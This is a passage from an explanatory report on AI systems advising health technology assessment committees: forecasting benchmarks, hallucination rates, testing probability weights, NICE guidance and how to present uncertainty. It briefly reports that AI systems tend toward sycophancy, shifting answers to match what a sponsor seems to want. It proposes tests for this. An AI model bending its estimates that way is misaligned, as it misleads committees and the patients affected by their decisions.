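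Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has an obvious interest, but the point is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also reports that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8, on a scale where 50 is coin-flipping and 100 is perfect foresight.

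A more important objection for health committees is that a system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by staying close to the current market price, which it is given and which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given and none had clearly beaten it. An adviser forecasting how long a cancer drug keeps working would have no market price to copy.

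Older results look worse for AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), professional forecasters outscored a team of the best AI bots in every quarter from the third of 2024 to the second of 2025, though those bots are now well out of date. The same article discusses papers that claimed AI had beaten superforecasters on questions whose answers were already known. This is a weaker test because the answers may have been in the training data.

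*Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes closer to an adviser's job. It used language models in place of the experts in a Delphi exercise, who give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. The models estimated success rates on computer-security tests. GPT-5.1 scored 0.129 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.128 (lower is better), while always stating the overall success rate would have scored about 0.163. On the largest test, the models' probabilities were off by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points on average, which is good calibration from systems now a generation or more behind. But the researchers could check those estimates at once, because each success rate on that test came from 1,507 tasks.

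These results justify some confidence in the best systems on questions that resolve soon. They may not hold for an adviser that runs a different system, or the same one with different tools or instructions. The subject of the question also matters. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* uses forecasts from prediction platforms as training data, and acknowledges that these may lean towards politics and economics.

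### Guessing at facts

An adviser also has to recognize when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks AI systems factual questions on a broad range of subjects and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate measures how often a system guessed instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right. The November figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

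| AI system | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |

Knowing more and guessing less are separate abilities. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and declined the other 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate system in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, with 68% correct, but its overall score is only 46, against Carbon's 54, because wrong answers lose marks.

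Committees should prefer independent figures like these to a developer's own. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its GPT-6 Astra announcement from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same system. The two tests presumably use different questions and count errors differently, but a committee that saw only the 2% would get a very different impression of the system from one that also saw the 50%.

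The rate matters because an adviser prone to guessing may put made-up numbers into the model. If nobody has published the cost of a hospital stay for some rare complication, it may make one up, and it may do the same with a weight it has no grounds for. The rate doesn't measure calibration, though, since a system could guess and add that it was only 20% sure. Whoever runs the adviser can test for made-up weights by asking for weights on a fictitious drug while giving almost no information about it. A good adviser will decline, or fall back on how similar drugs have done and say so.

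### Why weights on models are harder to check

An election forecast can be checked on election night, but the three models of the invented drug would take years to test. Model C is the easiest to refute, because a few more years of follow-up would show whether the benefit stops when the trial ends. Distinguishing model A from a slow version of model B could take decades. By then, many patients in the comparison group may have switched to the new drug, making the two models harder to tell apart.

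Evidence on survival with cancer drugs often comes late. *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data* (Kang, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) examined 301 NICE appraisals published from 2011 to 2023. In 70% of them, fewer than half of the patients in the main trial had died when the company submitted its evidence, and in 39% fewer than a fifth had. For about a quarter of the appraisals, the number of deaths was missing or unclear, and Kang and colleagues assumed it was very low. Without those appraisals, the 70% falls to roughly 60%.

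Even when better data arrive, nobody may use them to check the earlier decision. Kang and colleagues note that NICE rarely revisits a decision outside the schemes that fund a drug temporarily while evidence is collected. An adviser could therefore give badly wrong weights for ten years without anyone noticing.

None of the three models will be exactly right, so "the probability that model A is correct" can never be scored. The adviser should restate the weight as a forecast that can be tested against later data, such as the chance that patients on the drug are still dying at a lower rate than the comparison group in year five. It can make dozens of such forecasts for drugs whose trials are still running, date them, and score them as results come in.

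The result for one drug is almost no evidence of an AI adviser's skill. With three possibilities, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on all of them, so lower is better. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would score 0.38 if model A came closest to the truth, 0.78 if B did and 0.98 if C did. Equal weights would score 0.67 in every case. The adviser would therefore look skilful only if A came closest, whatever its real ability.

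Suppose an adviser gives similar drugs a 50% chance of a lifelong effect, but the true share is 30%. A standard test would need about 47 of these drugs with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. That error would change the decision on the invented drug, which passes with a 50% weight on model A and just fails with 30%.

### Checking past extrapolations against later data

Drugs that have left temporary funding are the best source of known outcomes. England's Cancer Drugs Fund pays for promising cancer drugs while trials continue, and NICE then appraises them again. For each drug, an analyst can compare the survival that each curve in the original submission predicted for a later date with what happened. Across many drugs, this shows how often the closest prediction came from assuming that the treatment effect lasts, fades or stops suddenly. Those shares can serve as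 starting weights for the next drug.

Christmas and colleagues made a small check of this kind when they compared waning assumptions with later trial data. The assumptions matched the data in only three of eight conclusive cases, which gives a 95% interval for the true success rate of about 9% to 76%, too wide to base a weight on. An AI adviser could help enlarge the sample, since most of the work is reading old submissions and digitising curves.

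NHS treatment records can add to the trial data. NICE's *HTA Lab projects* (the HTA Lab is the NICE team that tries out new methods) describes a review of how committees used these records in a sample of appraisals that had left the fund. The review led to recommendations for using the records more consistently. All patients in the fund receive the new drug, so the records show how long they live, but the records alone can't show how much longer they live than they would without the drug.

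The drugs in the fund also tended to start with thin evidence. After adjusting for other differences, Kang and colleagues found that committees sent 30% of drugs with very immature survival data to the fund, compared with 12% of those with mature data. Shares calculated from the fund may therefore not apply to a drug with data from a long trial.

Past drugs can also mislead when used to test the AI itself. An adviser asked for weights based on the 2018 evidence on pembrolizumab may have been trained on the later results. Removing the drug's name may not help, because the number of patients and the trial's dates can identify it. A fair test uses results published after the system's training ended, or forecasts recorded now and scored later. The old cases can still supply starting weights, since these depend only on how the drugs performed.

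### Repeating the question and changing its wording

While they wait for outcomes, committees can at least check whether an adviser gives a stable answer. The AI analysts that Bertran and colleagues tested changed their conclusions with the wording of the request, even though they were estimating effects from data. Data constrain the weight an adviser puts on a model even less, so that weight may also change with the wording.

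The adviser should ask for the weights perhaps 20 times in fresh sessions, with several neutral wordings, and report the spread as well as the average. For the invented drug, each 10 points of weight on model A adds £1,440 of net benefit per patient. At a threshold of £30,000, the spread doesn't affect the decision if every answer is above the 31% switching value. If the answers range from 25% to 60%, the decision depends on which answer the adviser reports.

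Developers can make a system repeat its answers by fixing its random seed or lowering its randomness setting, though a probability it repeats every time may still be wrong. NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) recommends both methods, along with checks of self-consistency and the use of different language models. Fixing the seed lets a reviewer reproduce an analysis, but it also hides how much the system's answers vary between runs, so the adviser should measure that variation before changing either setting.

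Running a second AI system from another developer is a better check, though systems trained on the same medical literature can share its mistakes. If the two disagree, the committee learns that the weight depends on the choice of system. Clever prompting can't replace this check. *Scalable Delphi* replaced its panel of imagined specialists with five imagined superforecasters, and whether this helped or hurt depended on the language model.

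NICE's principles warn that AI systems tend to align their answers with what the user seems to believe or want (sycophancy), so a committee should test separately whether the sponsor's name changes the weights. The three-way test of an adviser's list of models, which compares a neutral request with a manufacturer's and a payer's, also works for weights. With 20 runs of each request, and answers that typically vary by 8 points from run to run, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a gap of more than 5 points is unlikely to be chance. A gap of 10 points would shift the invented drug's net benefit by about half of its +£2,800. The evidence is the same each time, so no such shift is justified. A committee that finds one should leave that adviser's weights out of the average.

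The committee can also compare the adviser's probabilities with those of specialists. Both should answer the same question separately, using the same evidence. Suppose the specialists give model A an average probability of 50% and the adviser gives it 20%. At a threshold of £30,000, net benefit is +£2,800 with the specialists' weight and −£1,520 with the adviser's. The committee should ask what the adviser is relying on. The adviser may have found long-term data on a similar drug that the specialists hadn't seen, or it may have no particular reason. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adviser has probably read the specialists' papers.

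Specialists can be badly calibrated too, and hardly anyone has scored them. NICE's principles recommend judging AI output against typical human error rates as well as against an ideal. Applying this to weights means having specialists and the AI adviser forecast the same set of outcomes, then scoring both.

### What NICE asks about AI in submissions

NICE's formal position is *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024). The web page is still labelled version 1.0, August 2024, but it now cites studies from 2025. NICE expects organisations to use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and to discuss their plans with NICE. They must declare the use of AI, explain the choice of method and report what people contributed. They should also check the results technically and against outside evidence, and report the risks they identified and what they did about them. Whoever submits the evidence remains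 accountable for all of it.

The statement suggests that generative AI may reduce structural uncertainty by helping to work out a model's structure, but warns that quality is likely to vary with the prompt, the language model and any special training. The suggestion that uncertainty may fall is optimistic, because an AI that finds a plausible fourth model for the invented drug has revealed structural uncertainty that already existed, and the range the committee sees may well get wider.

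NICE considers it higher-risk to use AI to estimate how much better one treatment is than another. It asks companies to run sensitivity analysis, compare the results with those from other suitable methods and interpret them alongside the clinical evidence. A weight on model A is a judgement about long-term treatment effect, so the same caution should apply. But none of the statement's 46 paragraphs deals specifically with probabilities that an AI system states, and a company could meet every request while submitting AI-generated weights with no record to support them.

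The October 2025 principles are more detailed, though advisory. Organisations should document their prompts and keep logs that include any data sources they considered and later left out. During early adoption, they should consider submitting a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one. People with relevant expertise should check the work at critical stages. The principles also describe AI's value in building complex models as uncertain. According to the accompanying NICE report, the principles will become part of the position statement.

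The HTA Lab is testing this. In one pilot, a company will use AI to prepare a new version of an old submission, and in another, an independent assessment group will review an AI-assisted submission. Neither will affect live guidance. NICE expects the pilots to produce a transparency checklist, which would be a natural place to ask where each probability came from.

### Labelling each probability

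Until someone has checked an adviser's probabilities against outcomes, the brief should at least give each probability one of three labels, so that readers don't mistake one kind for another.

| Label | When it applies | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Counted from data | Someone counted outcomes in named cases, or fitted the probability to patient data | The number of cases or patients, and the source |
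| Judged by experts | People with relevant experience gave the number itself | How many people, their range, and whether they had seen the ICERs |
| Judged by the AI | Everything else | The system and version, the number of runs, their range, and its score on past forecasts or "no record" |

Borderline cases get the label that implies weaker evidence. If a specialist wrote that the effect would "probably last" and the AI adviser turned this into 70%, the number is the AI's judgment. If the adviser chose which past drugs to count, the share is still counted from data, but the brief should list the drugs because a different selection could change the share.

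A calculated probability gets the same label as the judgements that go into it. The 60% chance that the invented drug is worth funding is labelled "judged by experts" because it depends on the specialists' weights, even though the 10,000 simulation runs behind it make it look like a measurement. If the adviser had supplied those weights, the label would be "judged by the AI", however many simulations it had run. The 98% under model A comes from trial data, so the adviser can call it "counted" as long as it adds "if the effect lasts for life".

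Weights labelled as the AI's judgment alone should enter the headline number only if the decision stays the same across all the AI's runs and under the weights from at least one other AI system. Suppose two systems give model A weights between 35% and 60%. At a threshold of £30,000, the drug passes throughout that range, so the adviser can report the average with its label. At £25,000, the decision changes within that range, so the adviser should give the conditional number instead and leave its own weights in the appendix.

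## Wording and drawing the range

An AI adviser still has to present its headline number and labelled probability to the committee in a sentence, and perhaps a chart. For the invented drug, these are £26,316 per QALY and a 60% chance that the drug is worth funding at £30,000, and the three models disagree. Researchers have compared many ways of presenting uncertain figures, mostly on students and the general public. None tested an HTA committee, so the experiments are a better guide to which formats mislead people than to which one a committee should get.

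### Words, numbers and both together

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance above 66% and "very likely" a chance above 90%. Its reports include a table of these meanings.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave members of the public in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports, as he described in a note to the panel (2016). One group read the sentences as printed and could look up the words' numerical meanings in a table. The other group saw the number beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

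If an adviser writes that a drug is "probably" worth funding, one committee member may think of 55% and another of 80%, and neither will know that they disagree. Writing "more likely than not (60%)" avoids this. Giving the 60% is also better than giving only a band such as "above 50%", because bands can overlap in ways few readers would guess. The IPCC's "likely", for example, covers everything above 66%, including the chances that count as "very likely".

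### What a range does to trust

Scientists and officials often assume that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. All of them then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

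| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Trust in the number fell by a full point with the verbal warning, but the small drop with the range was not statistically significant. Across all four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal warnings by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it just as much.

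In the third experiment, printing a range alone significantly lowered trust in the number, but printing it with the best estimate did not. This is another reason to keep the best estimate, which committees need anyway. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than those who saw "116,000" did, so an adviser that writes "the estimated ICER" tells the committee nothing about uncertainty.

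People were also poor at judging how wide a range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, readers' perception of the figure's uncertainty did not change significantly. A member who reads that the invented drug's net benefit runs from −£8,000 to +£10,000 may not know whether that range is wide. The adviser should add that it crosses zero, so the models disagree about the decision.

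In the fourth experiment, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it. This is reassuring for committees whose members start with opposing views.

However, all these figures were official statistics with fairly modest margins of error. An ICER is a forecast, and its uncertainty may be large enough to reverse a decision. Readers can also misuse a number they trust.

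### Decisions made from probabilities

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested decisions directly by giving 304 American students a computer game about road maintenance. On each of 120 winter nights, a player could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or do nothing and be fined $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting is cheaper on average when the chance of freezing is above one-sixth, or about 17%, so this is a threshold decision much like a drug appraisal.

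Every player saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). Others got advice on whether to salt, from a program that applied the 17% rule correctly.

| Shown with the temperature | Average loss per night, compared with the best choice | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance as a frequency | $205 | 2.82 |
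| Chance as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Advice only | $293 | 2.21 |
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |

Players who saw a chance, as either a percentage or a frequency, lost significantly less than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecast more. The difference between the two formats was too small to matter.

These figures come from the 150 players who began with the more accurate forecasts. Halfway through, LeClerc doubled the forecast errors. Everyone did worse, but players who saw the chance of freezing did less badly. Another 134 players began with the inaccurate forecasts, and among them the format made no significant difference. Probabilities may not help an adviser much if its first few forecasts are inaccurate.

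Players who got correct advice did no better than players who got none. LeClerc suspected that they ignored the advice because nobody had explained the threshold behind it, and because it usually told them to salt on nights that turned out not to freeze. In a later version of the game, on false alarms, adding a probability to the advice improved both compliance and decisions. A brief that only recommends funding the hypothetical drug would leave out the probability and the threshold.

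Players who saw probabilities could use them, but didn't know how high the chance of freezing had to be before they should salt. When it was between 17% and 23%, they salted less often than players without probabilities, although salting was the right choice. Only two of the 155 players who saw a chance of freezing mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the fine. The few who reported a cut-off put it at around 30%, far above the correct 17%.

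A committee that learns only that the drug has a 60% chance of being worth funding has the same problem. The switching value helps because it gives the committee a cut-off. The drug passes at £30,000 if the weight on a lifelong effect is above 31%, and the specialists put that weight at 50%.

LeClerc also quotes Michael Walsh, a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists in 2013 that 61 models of a storm's track were no help to him. He wanted "less data and more decision-level information".

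### Charts that people can read

A fan chart draws a forecast as a line surrounded by shaded bands, with the darkest band covering the likeliest outcomes. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank of England working paper, compared fan charts with five other ways of showing an inflation forecast. They tested 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and economics PhD students. (The experts came through the researchers' own contacts.)

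The public and the experts both found a bare line that didn't show uncertainty easiest to understand. The public rated it 4.9 out of 7 and the experts 6.2, with the fan chart second at 4.1 and 5.8. But half of the public took the bare line to mean there was little uncertainty, though it gave no information about it. Experts were much more likely to notice that the information was missing.

Roughly 80% of the public and more than 95% of experts understood the central forecast, with little difference between formats. The formats did differ when people had to work out the chance that inflation would fall within a given range.

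| Format | Share of the public who got the probability right |
|---|---|
| Fan chart with 70% and 90% bands | 50% |
| Speedometer (a dial with a probability for each zone) | 42% |
| Box plot | 42% |
| Single 99% range | 17% |

About 80% of the experts got it right from the fan chart. Both groups disliked the speedometer.

The remaining format matters most for an adviser with several models. It showed nine dots, one for each forecaster's most likely value, much as the US Federal Reserve plots its policymakers' views. The dots show how much forecasters disagree, not how likely any outcome is, yet many people took them to mean that uncertainty was low. More than three-quarters of the public also read specific probabilities into the dots or the bare line, though neither showed any. Nearly all the experts saw that there was too little information to do this. Readers would be likely to make the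 same mistake with a chart showing one dot each for models A, B and C.

In a frequency dot plot, each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. For the invented drug, the plot would have 20 dots of 5% each, with 12 on the side where the drug is worth funding and eight on the other. McMahon and colleagues did not test this design. LeClerc found little difference between frequencies and percentages in words, which is a reason not to expect much from changing the format alone.

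In a second experiment, McMahon and colleagues had 1,600 participants predict inflation, see a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan chart, and then learn the actual figure, which differed from the forecast. Before they learned the actual figure, the line group's predictions were about 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast than the fan-chart group's. After the most damaging misses, the fan-chart group was closer by about 0.25 points. Once the bank issued a new forecast, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

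People were still overconfident. When asked for a range that would almost certainly contain the true figure, most gave one narrower than the range covering the middle half of past inflation figures. Fan charts widened people's ranges a little, and charts showing 90% of outcomes widened them more than charts showing 70%. An adviser that draws an interval should therefore prefer a wide one. McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios, which is unfortunate because the Bank of England had just switched to them.

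### The Bank of England without a central forecast

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation near 2%. Like a health technology assessment (HTA) committee, it votes on a definite action using models that may be wrong. The Bank used to publish a most likely path for inflation and growth, with a fan chart showing the uncertainty around it. After the Bank failed to foresee a lasting rise in inflation, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed its forecasting.

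MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reports that Bernanke said in April 2024 that the Bank of England's fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", received little public attention and should be dropped. He wanted the Bank to give the central forecast less prominence and regularly publish alternative scenarios. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, he expected scenarios to show the public the reasons for policy choices, the risks to the forecast and how well the committee's plans would hold up. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations.

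The Bank of England adopted the scenario approach in 2025, according to Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. Its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) still had a central projection with scenarios beside it. In April 2026, with the war in Iran disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast.

All three scenarios depended on energy prices and on "second-round effects", in which wages and other prices rise in response. In A, the energy shock was short and weak demand prevented second-round effects. In B, energy prices peaked at about the same level as in A but stayed higher, with modest second-round effects. In C, energy prices rose sharply and stayed high, with much stronger second-round effects. Reuters (2026) reported that inflation in A would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year.

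Rate-setters have used the scenarios to reason conditionally. According to investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026), committee member Swati Dhingra said in May that policy looked tight enough to avoid a rate rise if scenario B came about. Members could accept that point even if they disagreed with her about how likely B was. Similarly, a specialist and an economist on an HTA committee could agree on what follows if the effect lasts for life, even if they disagreed about how likely that is.

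Some former rate-setters told Central Banking that scenarios were still the best approach in such uncertain times. Alan Taylor, a serving rate-setter, argued in his speech *Central reservations* (2026) that scenarios can't replace a central forecast because each one departs from some baseline. He also defended the fan chart, saying that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Most central banks seem to be combining the two methods. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), from the BIS, which serves central banks, describes scenarios as a growing complement to fan charts.

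A list of scenarios with no headline number suits drug appraisals less well than interest rate decisions. The Bank can change rates at its next meeting, so it can wait to see which scenario is coming true. An HTA committee has to say yes or no now, and NICE rarely reopens its decisions.

### Why the middle scenario looks likeliest

Taylor repeats a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate if people wrongly assume the middle one is central. None of the experiments above tested this opinion, but the mistake is plausible because readers of fan charts have learned that the most likely outcome is in the middle. Names can strengthen the impression. The Bank used letters, but investingLive's summary called the scenarios mild, moderate and severe, and "moderate" sounds like the sensible choice.

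The April scenarios show how hard it is to interpret a middle scenario. Taylor reconstructed the central forecast that the Bank's usual method would have given, and it lay between A and B. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which Bank staff later used to find the mix of scenarios that best reproduced the range of inflation outcomes British firms expected. The best mix put nearly two-thirds of the weight on B, one-third on C and almost none on A. A reader who treated B as the best guess would have expected too much inflation by the usual method and too little by the firms' expectations.

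Those weights measure how much each scenario's spread of outcomes helps to match the chosen benchmark, not how likely the scenario is. Brignone and colleagues point out that policymakers may prefer a different benchmark. When the researchers matched interest rates to market prices instead, C's weight rose to two-fifths. C was meant to be extreme, since staff had set its energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. Even so, leaving it out cut the mix's coverage of inflation risks from 99% to between 87% and 89%.

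For the invented drug, treating the middle scenario as the most likely would reverse the decision. Many analysts would label the three ICERs "low" (£20,000), "central" (£33,333) and "high" (£50,000), and a committee that took the central figure as the best estimate would reject the drug at a threshold of £30,000. But that figure comes from model B, which is in the middle only because its ICER falls between the other two. The specialists gave B a weight of 30% and model A 50%, and the drug passes on the weighted average.

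An adviser should name each scenario by its assumption, such as "effect lasts for life", "effect fades" and "effect stops with the trial". If it has defensible weights, it should print them beside the names. It should not add a fourth scenario just to avoid having a middle one, because an extra scenario can change the result of some calculations, including equal weighting and minimax regret.

Scenarios should also change one thing at a time where possible. Taylor objected that the Bank's three scenarios varied energy prices and second-round effects together, so readers could not tell how much each mattered. He had to plot all nine combinations to separate them. Models A, B and C differ only in how long the effect lasts. Also raising the drug's hospital costs in model C would make that scenario harder to interpret.

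### Drawing a range across models

The probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) interval for model A, +£200 to +£19,800, contains 95% of that model's runs. The ends of the range across the three models, −£8,000 to +£10,000, are the average results of models C and A. This range has no such percentage attached, and adding another model could move either end. If a chart shows both as a bar with a marker in the middle, readers can't tell them apart.

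With the specialists' weights, about 39% of the pooled runs fall outside the range. Half of model A's runs give a net benefit above +£10,000. Someone who mistook the range for a confidence interval would wrongly think that results outside it were very unlikely.

The pooled runs form two humps, one near +£10,000 and a lower one around −£3,500. The average of +£2,800 is close to the bottom of the shallow dip between them, although the reader would also expect the most likely result to be near the centre. The average is still the right figure to compare with zero, but it would be wrong to make the shading darkest around it. Brignone and colleagues also found two humps when they combined the April scenarios for interest rates.

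A less misleading chart has three separate bars with no shading between them. Each bar is labelled with its assumption and shows the interval from that model's PSA. The intervals run from +£200 to +£19,800 for A, from −£11,800 to +£7,800 for B and from −£17,800 to +£1,800 for C. A line at zero marks where the decision changes.

When the disputed assumption lies on a scale, the adviser can show the switching value on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the share of the possible benefit after the trial that patients actually get, from none to all. Net benefit rises in a straight line from −£8,000 to +£10,000 and crosses zero at the switching value, a share of about 0.44. A clinician can consider whether patients are likely to get a larger share than that. The chart contains no probabilities, so readers have less reason to think the middle of the line is the most likely outcome. However, the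 chart is untested, and some readers may still make that mistake.

### The acceptability curve

The standard graph of uncertainty in HTA is the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. To draw it, an analyst picks a threshold, calculates the share of PSA runs in which the treatment has the highest net benefit of any option, and repeats this for other thresholds. With only one alternative, that is the share of runs with a positive net benefit. The table shows four points on the curve for the invented drug, assuming the standard deviation within each model stays at £5,000.

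| Threshold per QALY | Average net benefit | Chance of being cost-effective, all three models | Chance under model A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | −£4,800 | 27% | 50% |
| £25,000 | −£1,000 | 47% | 84% |
| £30,000 | +£2,800 | 60% | 98% |
| £35,000 | +£6,600 | 70% | Over 99% |

The acceptability curve shows how much the answer depends on the threshold, which helps a committee that works with a range of thresholds. But Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007), in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*, object that it mixes up the size of the net benefit with the precision of the estimate. Suppose that, at a given threshold, one drug has an average net benefit of £100 with a standard deviation of £400, and another has £2,500 with a standard deviation of £10,000. The curve shows a 60% chance of being cost-effective for both,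 but a wrong decision about the second could cost far more per patient. The researchers prefer to report the value of further research and intervals for net benefit, which keep size and precision separate.

Readers also treat 50% as a pass mark, but a drug with a 49% chance of being cost-effective can still have a positive average net benefit, as in the earlier example with different weights. Al (2013), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves revisited*, defends the curve, arguing that many complaints come from using it as a decision rule, which was never its purpose. Al thinks it still describes uncertainty usefully alongside other tools, such as plots of the simulated costs and health gains. That is reasonable, but a committee that has to decide will be tempted to use any percentage it gets as a rule.

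The curve also depends on how many options are compared, so it can change even when the evidence stays the same. O'Mahony and van Rosmalen (2011), in *How cost-effectiveness acceptability curves vary with the number of treatment strategies compared*, argue that this makes it a poor objective measure of uncertainty. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented drug also sells an almost identical version at the same price. The 60% of runs that favour the drug would split between the two versions, about 30% each, while current care kept its 40%. Current care would then appear most likely to be the best choice, although the evidence had not changed.

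The curve looks like a cumulative probability chart, but it may not run from 0% to 100%. It starts above zero if the drug saves money in some runs, and it never reaches 100% if the drug harms health in some runs. An adviser would do better to state in words the probability at the committee's own thresholds, say which models it covers, and put the curve in an appendix.

### The same result written three ways

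The adviser could give the committee just the headline number:

> The drug costs £26,316 per QALY.

Members would find a bare number easy to read, but the evidence on whether they would trust it is mixed. Readers of official statistics trusted a bare figure slightly more than one with a range, while LeClerc's players trusted a bare temperature forecast less than one with a probability, and made their worst decisions with single values. Members would probably also underestimate the uncertainty, as half of the public did with the bare inflation forecast. Experts noticed the missing uncertainty more often, so economists on the committee might ask about it when others didn't. If the effect later faded, the committee might also lose more trust in the adviser than if it had seen the uncertainty at the start.

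A list of scenarios would look like this:

> The drug costs £20,000 per QALY if its effect lasts for life, £33,333 if it fades and £50,000 if it stops when the trial ends.

The assumptions are clear, and a member can ask a clinician about them. But two of the three figures, including the middle one, are above £30,000, so a quick reader may conclude that the drug should be rejected. Readers may also invent probabilities for the scenarios, as people did for the dots. No experiment has tested this directly, and the Bank of England's experience shows only that skilled rate-setters can reason from a list. The list also leaves the committee without a single number to compare with its threshold.

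The adviser could instead give the number with its condition and switching value:

> The drug costs £26,316 per QALY if there is a 50% chance that its effect lasts for life, which is the specialists' estimate. It costs less than £30,000 per QALY as long as that chance is above 31%.

This keeps the headline number; in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, leaving it out lowered trust. It also uses figures instead of a vague warning and gives readers the cut-off that LeClerc's players lacked. Health modellers have reached a similar view from experience. *It's Not the Model, It's the Way You Use It* (Partington and Karnon, 2020) quotes a team who had built 33 early models of new health technologies and felt that scenario and threshold analyses gave non-experts the most insight. The team also warned of "pseudo-certainty" in results.

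The evidence favours this version, although nobody has tested this exact wording on a committee. Two percentages in two sentences are a lot to take in, and adding the 60% chance of being cost-effective would make them easy to confuse, so that figure should go elsewhere. A note should explain that the 31% assumes the remaining weight stays split 3 to 2 between models B and C. The 31% also applies only at £30,000. For a committee considering £25,000, the adviser should add that the chance would have to be above 58%.

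A stated condition also makes it easier to learn from errors. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the Bank's first review of this kind, followed from another of Bernanke's recommendations. According to Taylor, the report found that the Bank's inflation forecast errors after the pandemic were historically large, but that changes in energy prices and other global factors explained much of the worst one. Staff could work that out because the forecast had specified an energy price path. If the invented drug's effect fades after approval, a brief that stated the 50% would show reviewers that the duration assumption had failed, even if the rest of the model was sound.

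## Reporting what more evidence would be worth

A committee that knows its decision depends on how long a drug's effect lasts may ask whether to wait for more evidence. An adviser can estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning more before deciding, in pounds of net benefit. The adviser can then compare that figure with the cost of a study and the health that patients would lose by waiting.

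### From perfect information to a particular study

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) comes from the same runs as the probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA):

EVPI = average of (best net benefit in each run) − best average net benefit

*Onzekerheid en Value of Information analyses* (Knies, Feenstra and colleagues, 2024), the Dutch guidance on the method, breaks the calculation into eight steps. In outline, the analyst averages each option's net benefit over all the runs and keeps the highest average. The analyst then takes the net benefit of the best option in each run, averages those figures and subtracts the highest average from before.

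With only two options, the EVPI also equals the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the average loss when it is wrong. Under model A, the invented drug has a negative net benefit in 2.3% of runs and loses about £1,870 on average in those runs, so the EVPI is about £42 per patient.

Committees usually want to know which doubt matters most. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from settling one uncertainty, or one group of them, while the rest remain:

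EVPPI = average of (best average net benefit once that uncertainty is settled) − best average net benefit now

To calculate by simulation what more evidence about an uncertainty would be worth, the analyst fixes one value for it, averages over many draws of everything else, and repeats this for many values. A thousand values with a thousand draws each requires a million model runs, which used to be a serious obstacle with slow models. When the uncertainty is which of three models to use, there are only three values to try.

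Real studies reduce uncertainty without removing it. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from a study of a given design and size:

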